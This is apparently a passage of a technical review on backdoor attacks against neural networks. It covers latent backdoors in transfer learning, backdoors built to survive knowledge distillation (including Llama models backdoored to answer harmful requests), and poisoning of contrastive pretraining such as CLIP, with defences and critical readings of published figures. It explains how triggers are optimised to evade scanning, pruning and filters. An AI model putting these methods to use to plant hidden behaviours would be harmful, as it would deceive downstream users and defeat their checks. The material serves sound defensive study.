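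High accuracy makes it likely that φ lies in the target's region, especially when the victim trains only the last layer. The scores are then linear functions of the features, so if the student correctly classifies every photograph whose features were averaged to make φ, it must also classify φ correctly. This reasoning applies to the iris experiment, where only one layer lay above K_t. The face recogniser had two layers above K_t, so it could classify every photograph correctly and still misclassify φ.

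The lemma's requirement that the student include the target class is easier to justify. Without that class, the trigger makes every face resemble someone the student has no label for. The student would still assign one of its labels, probably the same one for most triggered images, but the attacker couldn't control which.

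## How well did latent backdoors work, and what removed them?

Latent backdoors worked on nearly every triggered image if the victim froze the layers that carried them, but stopped working when the victim retrained earlier layers. Yao and colleagues measured both effects in 2019 on image classifiers with up to 16 layers. They also tried three other defences, which either missed the backdoor or made the student model much less accurate.

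### The four main tests

In the digit test, the teacher classifies the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and the student 5 to 9. In the traffic sign test, the teacher sorts German signs into 43 classes and the student sorts US signs into 17. The other two tests start from VGG-Face. One student recognises the faces of 65 public figures who are not in VGG-Face's training data, and the other identifies 520 people by their irises.

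Yao and colleagues took the attacker's images of the target from the same collection as the victim's training images, with no image in both sets, which they call the ideal case for the attacker. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of images. The accuracy of students built from a poisoned teacher was measured in attacks that used several target images.

| Student's task | Target images | Attack success rate | Success with one target image | Clean accuracy, poisoned teacher | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned teacher |
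|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 45 | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 45 | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises | 3 | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

With 50 target images or fewer, the attack succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. The triggered images came from outside the student's training data and showed digits from 0 to 4, German signs, or people who did not appear in that data. Putting the trigger on the student's own test images gave about the same success rates.

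"Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" doesn't report how often an unpoisoned student would put the test images in the target class. An unpoisoned digit classifier has to assign every 0 to 4 to one of its five classes, so each class receives 20% of them on average, even without a backdoor. This baseline hardly affects the 96.6% success rate, but it makes the 46.6% rate from a single target image less impressive.

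Yao and colleagues believe that the single-image attack did worst on digits because a small network has less freedom to adjust its features. Network size can't be the whole explanation, because the face and iris tests used the same network and their success rates differed by 14 points. That network, VGG-Face, had already learned to tell people apart by their faces, so one portrait probably gives a good idea of the features that other portraits of the same person will have. It had not been trained to do the same with irises. Using three iris images instead of one raised the success rate to 100%.

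The single-image figures are averages over 16 to 20 runs. They may combine runs where the attack worked almost perfectly with runs where it failed, because the student model tends to give all triggered images the same label.

The attacker also needs images of people or signs other than the target, but not many. For faces, photographs of eight other people were enough for a 100% success rate, and photographs of two gave 83.6%. Four photographs of each person worked as well as a hundred, and two of each gave 93.1%.

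The choice of trigger mattered much more. On traffic signs, Yao and colleagues tried 100 random colour patterns instead of the one they had computed, and none reached a success rate of 20%. In Yao's dissertation, plain white, yellow and blue squares stayed below 5.5%. With 17 classes, the average class would receive about 6% of the images without any backdoor, so the plain squares may have had no effect. So the attacker can't pick a convenient trigger, such as a yellow sticky note or an existing tattoo, and has to use whatever pattern the computation produces.

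### Did the students lose accuracy?

Students of the poisoned teacher classified clean images of digits, traffic signs and irises slightly more accurately than students of the original teacher. On faces, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, so the face recogniser made about three times as many errors. Yao and colleagues call the two face accuracies comparable and conclude that the attack does not compromise the student's accuracy on clean images. The slides for the conference talk list the 5.6-point drop on the same page as the claim that accuracy is unharmed.

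The loss also appeared when they changed the layers involved. These are the results for faces with different values of K_t (the attacker's layer) and K (the number of frozen layers):

| K_t | K | Clean accuracy, poisoned teacher | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 91.8 | 97.7 |
| 14 | 15 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 94.0 | 97.4 |

The attack succeeded every time in all three cases. (The unpoisoned figure for 14 frozen layers is 97.7% here and 97.4% in the main results, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.) Planting the backdoor one layer higher reduced the loss to 3.4 points but made the backdoor easier to erase.

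A victim would notice the drop in accuracy only by comparing the student with one built from a clean teacher. That comparison is easy if the attacker has uploaded an altered copy of a well-known model such as VGG-Face. If the attacker presents the teacher as a new model, the victim has no clean version to compare it with, and an accuracy of 91.8% may look acceptable.

The preprint, the conference slides and Yao's dissertation all give the same main figures. They describe one set of experiments by one team, so their agreement does not independently confirm them.

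### Target images from other sources

An attacker usually can't take target images from the victim's own collection, so Yao and colleagues ran three more tests with target images from elsewhere. For one test, they photographed stop signs on the street with smartphones. For the iris and politician tests, they found the target's pictures through Google. The victims' iris images were smartphone photographs of eight volunteers, and their pictures of politicians came from YouTube videos of members of Congress.

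| Student's task | Attacker's images of the target | Success with all images (%) | Success with one image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs | Street photographs of stop signs | 100 | 67.1 |
| Irises of 8 people | 5 irises cropped from portraits | 90.8 | 77.1 |
| Faces of 13 politicians | 10 low-resolution portraits | 99.8 | 90.0 |

The number of stop sign photographs is 10 in one paragraph of the preprint and 16 in another. In all three tests, the success rates were close to those in the ideal case, so the target's features matched well enough despite the different cameras and lighting. The iris result is the most surprising, since the attacker had only five small crops from ordinary portraits. Clean accuracy was between 88.8% and 97.1% with all the images, but without figures for an unpoisoned teacher, there is no way to tell how much the attack lowered it.

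Yao and colleagues also used the politicians to test an attacker who doesn't know which target the victim will include. They planted backdoors for up to nine people in one teacher model. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets, then fell gradually to about 60% with nine, while the student's accuracy hardly changed. They explain that each additional trigger makes it harder for the attacker's training to converge.

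An attacker who has to guess the target can do better with nine weaker backdoors than with three strong ones. Suppose nine candidates are equally likely to become president. If the attacker targets three of them, the winner is among those three a third of the time, so a triggered image has about a 33% chance of success overall. Targeting all nine guarantees that the winner is included and raises the chance to about 60%. If three candidates had an 80% chance of winning between them, the attacker would do better to target only those three.

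These tests used real photographs, but the team added every trigger by editing pixels in the image file. Yao acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because someone standing in front of a door camera can't edit the picture. The dissertation also tests physical objects as triggers for ordinary backdoors in face recognisers, which the attacker plants by data poisoning. Stickers and face tattoos worked well, while earrings gave mixed results. Yao attributes the difference to position, since models trained on frontal portraits rely mostly on the face itself. The latent backdoor's trigger was in a corner of the image, usually away from the face. An intruder would have to hold up a printed copy in that corner of the frame, and Yao and colleagues did not test whether that would work.

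### Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning and blurring

Yao's team tested all their defences on the face recogniser, starting with Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. The original version for images searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign a given label to every image, and flags the label if that pattern is unusually small. It found nothing in the teacher, which has no label for the target person. On the student, it produced a pattern that looked very different from the real trigger. It also failed to detect the backdoor in a student that did not include the target person.

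Yao and colleagues suspect that Neural Cleanse fails because it searches for pixel patterns that change the final label, while the attacker linked the trigger to features in between. They offer this only as an intuition, and it doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse misses the real trigger, which covers 4% of the image and moves every face to the target label. Neural Cleanse looks for this kind of pattern, so a more thorough search might find it. They also don't report how suspicious the method rated the target label, which could stand out even if the reconstructed pattern looks wrong.

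The fine-pruning defence (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removes the neurons that contribute least on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on neurons that are otherwise idle. It then fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. In some of their tests, it reduced the success rate of ordinary backdoors to 0%. When Yao and colleagues applied it to the student, the latent backdoor's success rate began to fall only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end, clean accuracy had fallen below 11.5%, too low for a face recogniser to be useful. Applying the method to the teacher had no noticeable benefit.

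A likely reason is that the trigger imitates the target person's features, so it activates many of the same neurons as real photographs of them. Clean images also use those neurons, so removing them damages normal recognition. The fine-tuning step probably did little because the team seems to have trained only the upper layers, although they don't specify this. Retraining the whole network should have been enough to erase the backdoor.

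The sensitivity to random patterns suggested that blurring might disrupt the trigger. When Yao and colleagues blurred the images before passing them to the student, the attack's success rate fell faster than clean accuracy, but by the time it was below 20%, clean accuracy was under 65%. They blurred only the images that the finished student classified. Training the student on blurred images too might have preserved more of its accuracy, but they didn't try this.

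### Retraining the frozen layers

The only defence that removed the backdoor was training more layers than the attacker recommended. Yao and colleagues planted the backdoor at layer 14 of the 16-layer face recogniser and varied the number of frozen layers from 15 to 0. With 14 or 15 frozen layers, the attack always succeeded. When the victim also trained layers before layer 14, the success rate was 0%.

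The victim used the same clean photographs in every case and didn't need to know the trigger, the target or that there was an attack. Freezing layers preserves the teacher's useful features, and here it also preserved the link between the trigger and the target.

The review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns more generally that reusing a backdoored feature extractor is risky, whether users keep it unchanged or fine-tune it. Whether the latent backdoor kept working depended on which of the two they did. However, this evidence comes from one network and one task, and the attacker had not tried to protect the backdoor against retraining.

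A victim who retrains on few photographs may overfit the model, which means that it adapts too closely to those photographs and does worse on new ones. In this test, clean accuracy fell as the victim retrained more layers, but the plotted scale starts at 80%, so the loss was far smaller than with pruning or heavy blurring. The victim had about 6,000 photographs of 65 people, or roughly 90 per person. Somebody with ten per person would probably lose more accuracy.

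Training an extra layer can also improve accuracy. In the iris test, students of the unpoisoned teacher reached 94.4% with 14 frozen layers and 90.4% with 15. A victim who compared the two would have retrained layer 15, and would probably have unknowingly erased a backdoor planted there. A backdoor at layer 14 would have survived, since it worked every time with 14 frozen layers.

The published results show that the victim has to retrain the earliest layer an attacker could use. Yao and colleagues suggest estimating that layer, perhaps by running the attack on the downloaded teacher, but they then advise the victim to "fine-tune the layers after that". If the earliest possible layer is 14, training only layers 15 and 16 would leave the backdoor intact. Starting at layer 13 would be safer than starting at 14. If a better-equipped attacker managed to use an even earlier layer, the victim might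 have to retrain the whole network.

### An attack designed to withstand pruning and retraining

In *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020) tested a later attack on faces, brain scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The attack was meant to survive several defences at once, and each of its three parts was aimed at a particular defence.

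The first part chooses which neurons will carry the backdoor. The attacker removes neurons from a clean model one group at a time, starting with the least active, and tracks its accuracy. The useful neurons are those a defender would remove only after accuracy had dropped. The attacker then retrains the model on clean data and keeps the neurons whose weights hardly change.

The second part designs a trigger that can pass an input filter. The filter is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal inputs, which tends to reproduce unusual ones badly. The attacker looks for a trigger that minimises

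$$\lambda_1\sum_j (v_j-f_j)^2+\lambda_2 R$$

Here f_j is the activation of a chosen neuron j, v_j is the activation the attacker wants, and R is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on triggered inputs. The first term is small when the trigger activates the chosen neurons strongly, and the second is small when the triggered input looks normal to the filter. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms.

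In the third part, the attacker prunes the model before planting the backdoor, then puts the removed neurons back. The backdoor can't depend on those neurons, so a defender who prunes them again doesn't remove it. Wang and colleagues tested the contribution of each part by leaving it out, with these attack success rates in percent:

| Version of the attack | Faces | ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 95.4 | 93.3 |
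| Randomly chosen neurons | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| Trigger designed without the autoencoder, tested against the filter | 0 | 45.4 |
| No pruning before planting, tested against pruning and fine-tuning | 31.5 | 38.2 |

All three parts of the attack helped. A defender had to prune more than 86% of the neurons to bring the success rate on faces close to zero, and this reduced clean accuracy to below 20%. Against a version without the first and third parts, pruning lowered the success rate to 10% and reduced accuracy by only 5%. Oddly, the complete attack has exactly the same success rate in every comparison, although the defences differ. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they applied all the defences together.

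It is hard to say whether this improves on the latent backdoor, which also resisted fine-pruning. Wang and colleagues cite that attack but did not run it, so they neither compared the two nor replicated the earlier result. The training methods also differ. Theirs pairs triggered inputs with one of the model's output labels, while the latent backdoor targets a class the teacher has no label for.

"Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" also assumes that the first K layers stay frozen and that the attacker knows K. It suggests finding K by querying the finished student, but an attacker who poisons the teacher has to act before the student exists. The paper's closest test of the frozen-layer assumption compares "partial" and "full-system" tuning. When the attacker made only small changes to the weights, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with partial tuning and more than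 40% with full-system tuning, and the paper notes that it may fail in some full-system cases. However, the paper defines the two terms inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the victim or the attacker trains the additional layers.

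## Do these backdoors survive knowledge distillation?

Ordinary backdoors usually don't survive distillation if the victim has their own clean data. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the teacher's outputs, whereas fine-tuning starts from the teacher's weights, including those that carry a backdoor. Since 2021, researchers have designed backdoors to survive distillation, but some of the reported successes come from triggers that also work on clean models.

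### How distillation works

The victim starts with an untrained student network, usually smaller than the teacher and often of a different design. They run each example in their transfer data (the data used for distillation) through both networks. Each network produces a score z_i for every class i, which the victim converts into probabilities:

$$p_i^{\tau}=\frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

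The temperature τ softens the output. If the teacher's scores for cat, dog and lorry are 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at τ = 1, and 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at τ = 2. The softened version shows more clearly that the teacher finds this cat more like a dog than a lorry, which the label "cat" does not convey. In the standard form that *BackWeak* gives, the student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{CE}(z_S,y)+\alpha\,\tau^2\sum_i p^{\tau}_{T,i}\log\frac{p^{\tau}_{T,i}}{p^{\tau}_{S,i}}$$

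The first term is the ordinary classification loss for the true label y. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's softened probabilities p_S match the teacher's p_T. The weight α balances the two terms, and τ² keeps the gradients at a similar size when the temperature changes. Other versions also match the networks' internal features or the relations between examples.

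This loss contains no triggered inputs if the transfer data is clean. If a poisoned teacher gave exactly the same outputs on that data as an unpoisoned one, the two losses would be identical, and the same training run would produce the same student. A backdoor can therefore pass from teacher to student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on clean inputs, or if the transfer data contains the trigger or something similar. A trigger may also fool almost any network, in which case it will work on the student even though no backdoor has passed.

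Yao and colleagues tested the latent backdoor only on students that copied the teacher's weights and kept some layers frozen, so their results don't show whether it survives distillation. They use the words "teacher" and "student", so the attack is easy to mistake for one on distillation.

### What happens to ordinary backdoors?

In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted ten triggers in teachers for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. The attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time in the teachers. After distillation on 10,000 clean images, they succeeded 0% to 17.8% of the time in the students, with seven of the ten below 5%. These students misclassified about a quarter of clean images, so ordinary mistakes would put roughly 3% of images in any given wrong class. Most of the backdoors therefore left no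 clear trace in the students.

Language models gave a similar result. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models, each with an existing backdoor that made it answer harmful requests, into clean 7-billion-parameter models using Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. None of the students had an attack success rate above 5.7%. Some of the teachers' backdoors were already weak, but even the strongest fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to rare triggers, which appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions or not at all. Rarity helps a trigger survive fine-tuning, as with RIPPLe's "cf", but in distillation it leaves the student with few or no examples to learn the backdoor from.

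By the same reasoning, a backdoor with a common trigger should transfer to the student more easily. *INK* (2023) uses a natural property of images as its trigger, so clean transfer data can already contain it. The poisoned teacher assigns the target class to images with that property, in effect giving the student poisoned labels. The attack success rate in the student was similar to the teacher's or higher, while four ordinary backdoors mostly failed.

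### Image attacks designed for distillation

In 2021, Ge and colleagues introduced the anti-distillation backdoor attack (ADBA), the first backdoor attack designed to survive distillation. The attacker trains a substitute student alongside the teacher to simulate the victim's distillation, and optimises the trigger to work on both models. According to De Muri and colleagues, ADBA assumes that the attacker knows the exact data the victim will use for distillation.

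*BackWeak* retested ADBA and compared it with a simpler attack that needs no substitute student. In the simpler attack, the attacker trains a clean teacher, computes a faint trigger that has almost no effect on it, and then fine-tunes the teacher on triggered images at a hundredth of the original learning rate. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead presents SCAR, an attack that hides the backdoor in the teacher so that it appears only after distillation.

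The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for 50 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Each range covers three student designs and three distillation methods. The last column gives the trigger's success rate on students distilled from an unpoisoned teacher. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and dataset | Success in teacher | Success in students | Students' clean accuracy | Trigger on unpoisoned students |
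|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 97.6 | 89.8–96.8 | 72.6–80.7 | 85.4–97.0 |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 60.8–99.9 | 84.7–90.6 | 3.4–4.5 |
| SCAR, CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 77.3–99.9 | 85.8–91.6 | – |
| ADBA, ImageNet | 90.1 | 53.8–96.0 | 13.9–54.4 | 0.8–1.4 |
| BackWeak, ImageNet | 99.9 | 69.7–98.5 | 62.6–75.8 | 2.3–4.0 |
| SCAR, ImageNet | 2.1 | 53.0–92.0 | 57.0–64.3 | – |

The ADBA figures come from a competing team that wrote its own version because the original code was not public, so they may understate what Ge and colleagues' attack can do. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked largely without a backdoor, and in six of the nine comparisons it fooled the unpoisoned student more often than the poisoned one. When the team weakened the trigger until it no longer affected clean models, its success in the poisoned students fell to between 7% and 19%. On ImageNet, the trigger had no effect on clean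 models, but the attack ruined the classifiers. The student with the 96.0% success rate already put most clean images in the target class, and the trigger raised that share by less than nine points. RIPPLe's baseline had the same problem on spam, where the filter let nearly everything through.

The evidence that BackWeak plants a real backdoor is much better. Its trigger had almost no effect on unpoisoned students, and the attacker and the victim had separate halves of the dataset. Even an unoptimised plain white square succeeded 75% to 91% of the time on CIFAR-10 students.

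Whether the backdoor passed to the students depended on the learning rate the attacker used to fine-tune the teacher. At the original rate, the backdoor worked every time in the teacher but only about 4% of the time in the students. At a hundredth of that rate, it worked at least 97% of the time in students of one design. *BackWeak* suggests that the higher rate keeps the response to the trigger separate from the clean task, while the lower rate also shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images, which the students copy. This agrees with the argument from the loss, although the success rates don't measure the shifts directly. At the lower rate, the teacher's clean accuracy also fell from 91% to about 87% or 88%.

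### A backdoor that appears only in the student

SCAR is aimed at victims who scan a teacher before using it. Like RIPPLe, it is a training run inside a training run. The inner run distils a substitute student S from the teacher T on clean images. The outer run changes the teacher's weights to minimise

$$L(T(x),y)+\alpha L(T(x'),y)+\beta L(S(x),y)+\gamma L(S(x'),y_t)$$

Here x′ is the image x with the trigger, y is its true label and y_t is the target class. The coefficients α, β and γ weight the terms. The teacher has to classify both versions of the image correctly. The student has to classify the clean version correctly and put the triggered version in the target class.

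To change the teacher in the right direction, the attacker needs to know how the student's final weights ω depend on the teacher's weights λ. If the student's training has reached a minimum of its loss, the gradient there is zero, and it must remain zero when λ changes slightly. This condition gives

$$\frac{\partial\omega}{\partial\lambda}=-H_{\omega\omega}^{-1}H_{\omega\lambda}$$

The first matrix holds the second derivatives of the student's loss with respect to its own weights, and the second holds the mixed derivatives with respect to both sets of weights. Inverting a matrix of this size is impractical, so Chen and colleagues approximate the result with a limited number of iterations. The formula also assumes that the student has finished training and that the inverse exists, but neither is certain for a neural network.

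The trigger succeeded in 1.5% of cases in the CIFAR-10 teacher but in 77% to 99.9% in its students. Neural Cleanse flagged no classes in two of the three teacher designs, and in the third it flagged two classes that weren't the target. The ImageNet teacher would be easier to notice, because its clean accuracy was almost six percentage points below an unpoisoned teacher's.

However, SCAR may owe much of its success to its trigger, which the attacker optimises in advance to fool an unpoisoned teacher and that teacher's student. With a white square instead, the success rate in SCAR's students was about 1% to 2%. Chen and colleagues list 0% for unpoisoned models, but this can hardly refer to the optimised trigger, since it was made to fool such models.

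*BackWeak* tested this with a simplified version of SCAR that has no substitute student. A strong trigger raised the share of target-class predictions by 90 points in an unpoisoned teacher, and after the attack it worked on the students 84% to 88% of the time. The simplified attack failed with BackWeak's faint trigger. The strong trigger may work on students because the teacher has learned to ignore a pattern that makes most networks misclassify, and the student doesn't inherit this resistance because it is never trained on the pattern.

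This probably doesn't explain everything. In the original experiments, using the substitute student raised the attack's success rate on one student design, EfficientViT, from 5–54% to 77–90%. Testing SCAR's trigger on students distilled from an unpoisoned teacher would show how much the poisoned teacher contributes. Either way, a clean scan of the teacher does not guarantee that the trigger will fail on the student.

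### Triggers that survive in language models

The first attempts with language models followed ADBA. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (2024), the attacker also optimises the trigger with a substitute student. The paper attributes part of the effect to the trigger's "adversarial characteristic", which raises the same doubt about whether the student has a backdoor.

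De Muri and colleagues instead built a trigger from several words that are each common in the expected transfer data but rarely occur together. The complete trigger almost never appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the unwanted behaviour, and the student learns these shifts. Li and colleagues' two-word trigger attack and TrojanLM both trained the model on counterexamples so that it would ignore incomplete triggers. In De Muri and colleagues' attack, the attacker drops every clean training example whose instruction contains any of the trigger words, so the teacher does not learn to ignore them individually.

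The attack succeeded up to about 60% of the time in the student models. The main experiments distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into one with 3 billion. Students of an unpoisoned teacher answered about 10% of harmful requests even without a trigger, or 20% after distillation on mathematics problems, so the backdoor does not account for the full 60%. The attacker has to guess which dataset the victim will use, but some backdoors still transferred strongly when the guess was wrong. The attack also works only if the victim trains the student on the teacher's probabilities, which contain these small shifts, and not just on its written answers.

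If the transfer data does contain the full trigger, the teacher may not be the main source of the backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared distilled students with reference students used to measure the effect of the poisoned data alone. For Llama and Gemma models, when the trigger was at the end of the prompt, the reference students learned the backdoor almost as well as the distilled students. For Qwen, where the student was smallest, the teacher was essential, mostly because of the text it generated.

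*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studied a distillation method in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Removing the differences between the teacher's probabilities for triggered and clean inputs greatly reduced the backdoor, so in this case the backdoor reached the student through the teacher's probabilities.

A student model can acquire a backdoor from poisoned transfer data even when its teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, added triggered images, which were altered so that a clean teacher assigned them to the target class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class.

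### Distillation without real data

Victims can't always obtain suitable data, for example when the teacher learned from private medical records. In data-free distillation, they use artificial or unrelated inputs. Some methods train a generator P to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree:

$$\max_P\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{KL}(T(x)\,\|\,S(x))\big]$$

D_KL is the same divergence as in the distillation loss. A poisoned teacher reacts strongly to the trigger and a new student doesn't, so a generator trained to produce inputs on which the two disagree can end up reproducing the trigger. The student then learns the teacher's response to it.

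Hong and colleagues tested their ten CIFAR-10 triggers with three data-free distillation methods. Depending on the method, three to eight triggers had success rates above 90% in the student. With one generator-based method, a small grid pattern succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 4.3% after distillation on clean images. Triggers spread over the whole picture mostly failed with this method.

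A method that uses no generator and instead cuts its training images from a single large photograph also passed on backdoors. Two of the triggers succeeded in nearly 100% of cases. Hong and colleagues suggest that one of them, which resembles random noise, may occur by chance when the method distorts the image patches, so data without a deliberate trigger can still activate the teacher's backdoor.

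One proposed defence gives less weight to suspicious images during distillation. To find them, it rearranges channels in the teacher's last layers, which disrupts normal recognition but often leaves a backdoor intact. If the teacher's prediction for an image doesn't change, the defence treats that image as suspicious. If this fails, the victim searches for a pattern that strongly alters the student's outputs and trains the student to ignore it. The defence reduced the grid pattern's success rate from 96.9% to 0.7% and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Another trigger still succeeded in a third of cases, and in one test the defence lowered accuracy by 20 points.

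### Can distillation remove a backdoor?

Training a new student on trusted data removes most backdoors that the attacker did not design to survive distillation, but it can require a lot of data. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, students trained with 10,000 images had a clean accuracy of 69% to 79%, compared with more than 90% for their teachers. The students were also smaller, which may explain part of the gap.

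*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li et al., 2021) uses the poisoned network itself as the student, rather than training a new one. The victim fine-tunes a copy of the network on a small set of clean data to serve as the teacher. The victim then trains the original network on the same data so that its attention maps, which show the parts of an image that its layers respond to, match the teacher's. This erased six kinds of backdoor with 5% of the clean training data and no obvious loss of accuracy. Because the student starts with the poisoned weights, training has to remove a backdoor that a new student would not start with.

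An attacker who controls distillation can also use it to plant a backdoor. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024), a larger language model acquires the backdoor of a small poisoned teacher by being trained to produce similar features. Neural Attention Distillation also matches internal features, but its teacher is first fine-tuned on clean data.

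## How do attacks built for one pre-training method work?

An attacker can also plant a backdoor during pre-training by corrupting the training data. A contrastive model learns which inputs belong together, so the attacker supplies examples that pair the trigger with the target class. A masked language model learns to fill in missing words, so the attacker teaches it to fill in wrong words when a text contains the trigger. Neither kind of pre-training uses labels from the downstream task, so the attacker doesn't need to control them. But an attacker who wants a particular result from the user's classifier may still have to guess its classes.

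### Contrastive learning

A contrastive model turns inputs into embeddings and learns from pairs. Training pulls the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes those of mismatched inputs apart. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from photographs and their captions on the web. An image encoder f produces an embedding f(a) for each photograph a, and a text encoder g produces an embedding g(b) of the same length for each caption b. For photograph i in a batch of N pairs, the standard loss is

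$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},\qquad s_{ij}=\cos\big(f(a_i),g(b_j)\big)$$

Here s_ij is the similarity between photograph i and caption j, and the temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is low when the photograph is much more similar to its own caption than to the others. CLIP adds the same loss from each caption to the photographs.

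Suppose a batch has three captions, about a kitchen, a basketball game and a harbour, and τ is 0.1. A photograph of a kitchen has a similarity of 0.6 with the kitchen caption and 0.1 with each of the other two. If the photograph is paired with the kitchen caption, the fraction is 0.987 and the loss is 0.013. If an attacker adds a trigger to the photograph and pairs it with the basketball caption, the fraction is 0.007 and the loss is 5.0. The loss pulls the poisoned pair together about 75 times as hard as the clean one, so a few poisoned pairs can affect the model far more than their share of the data suggests. The caption ties the photograph to a class, even though the attacker hasn't labelled anything.

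### Poisoned captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tried this on CLIP-style models with about 30 million parameters, trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of three million captioned images from the web. They added a small chequered patch to various photographs and paired these with captions about the target class, taken from elsewhere in the collection. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate was about 50%. The victim in this test used the model as a zero-shot classifier, which needs no fine-tuning. The victim describes each class in words, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the description whose embedding is most similar to the image's.

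It isn't entirely clear what the 50% measures. The team trained 32 models for each poisoning rate, and in a related test they measured the share of models that made the intended mistake. If they did the same here, the 50% is a share of models, not the share of images that a single poisoned model would misclassify.

The captions had to vary because training can lower the loss for a poisoned pair by moving either the image's embedding or the caption's, and the attack works only if the image's embedding moves. With a single caption, training could just as well move that caption's embedding towards the triggered images. With many captions, changing how the image encoder responds to the patch is easier than moving all the captions' embeddings. After the attack, pairs of unrelated photographs with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary photographs.

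The number of poisoned pairs mattered more than their share of the data. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack worked about equally well whether the collection had 50,000 examples or three million. With 75, it weakened once the collection grew beyond a million. Larger models were also easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test larger models or collections, so these trends may not hold at larger scales.

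The attacker needs to know the name of the target class, but needs no pictures of it and none of the user's data. However, the backdoor was less reliable when the user trained a classifier on the image embeddings, and in some cases it was present in the zero-shot classifier but not in the trained one. Carlini and Terzis don't explain this. One possible reason is that the attack moves the embeddings of triggered images towards those of captions, which a zero-shot classifier uses to identify classes. A trained classifier learns its classes from photographs, whose embeddings may lie somewhat apart from those of the captions.

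### Pictures without captions

Many image models learn from pictures alone. The training program makes two views of each picture by cropping it at random, changing its colours and so on, and treats them as a matching pair. Training makes the encoder's embeddings of the two views similar. Some methods, such as MoCo v2, also push the embeddings of different pictures apart, while others, such as BYOL, do not.

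Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, attacked such methods by putting a trigger on pictures of the target class. They used about 127,000 pictures from 100 classes of ImageNet and poisoned some 650 of them, or 0.5%. This was half of all the pictures of the target class. After pre-training, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean, labelled pictures. They report how many triggered test pictures the classifier wrongly put in the target class. The test set had 4,950 pictures from other classes, so these counts convert into success rates:

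| Pre-training method | Wrongly in target class, poisoned model | Success rate | Wrongly in target class, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 1,442 | 29% | 15 |
| MSF | 830 | 17% | 13 |
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 9% | 23 |

These are averages over ten combinations of target class and trigger, and the results varied widely. With BYOL, the success rate was about 74% for gas masks and 6% for vacuum cleaners. The attack did not lower clean accuracy.

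In an experiment with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a trigger meant to make the classifier choose "Rottweiler" also made it choose other breeds of dog. This could help an attacker who knows only roughly which classes the user will have.

Saha and colleagues suggest that the attack works because the trigger always looks the same, which makes it easy to recognise, and appears only with the target class, so the model comes to treat it as part of that class. They also tested whether the attack works because one view sometimes includes the trigger and the other does not, so that training makes the trigger resemble the dog. When they showed the trigger in only one of the two views, the number of wrongly classified pictures fell from 461 to 52, which is evidence against that explanation.

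### Separating the trigger from the object

The control experiment doesn't rule out the idea entirely. Even when only one view had the trigger, both views could show the same dog, so the model could match them by the dog and ignore the trigger. *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack, CorruptEncoder, that removes this option. It cuts the dog out of its photograph and pastes it next to the trigger on an unrelated background. Sometimes one random crop shows only the dog and the other shows only the trigger. To make these two views similar, the model has to learn similar embeddings for the dog and the trigger.

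The attacker can't control the cropping but can arrange the picture so that this split happens often. For crops of size s, let p₁(s) be the probability that a crop lies inside the object, and p₂(s) the probability that a crop includes the whole trigger and no part of the object. If S is the largest possible crop size, the attacker maximises

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^{S}p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

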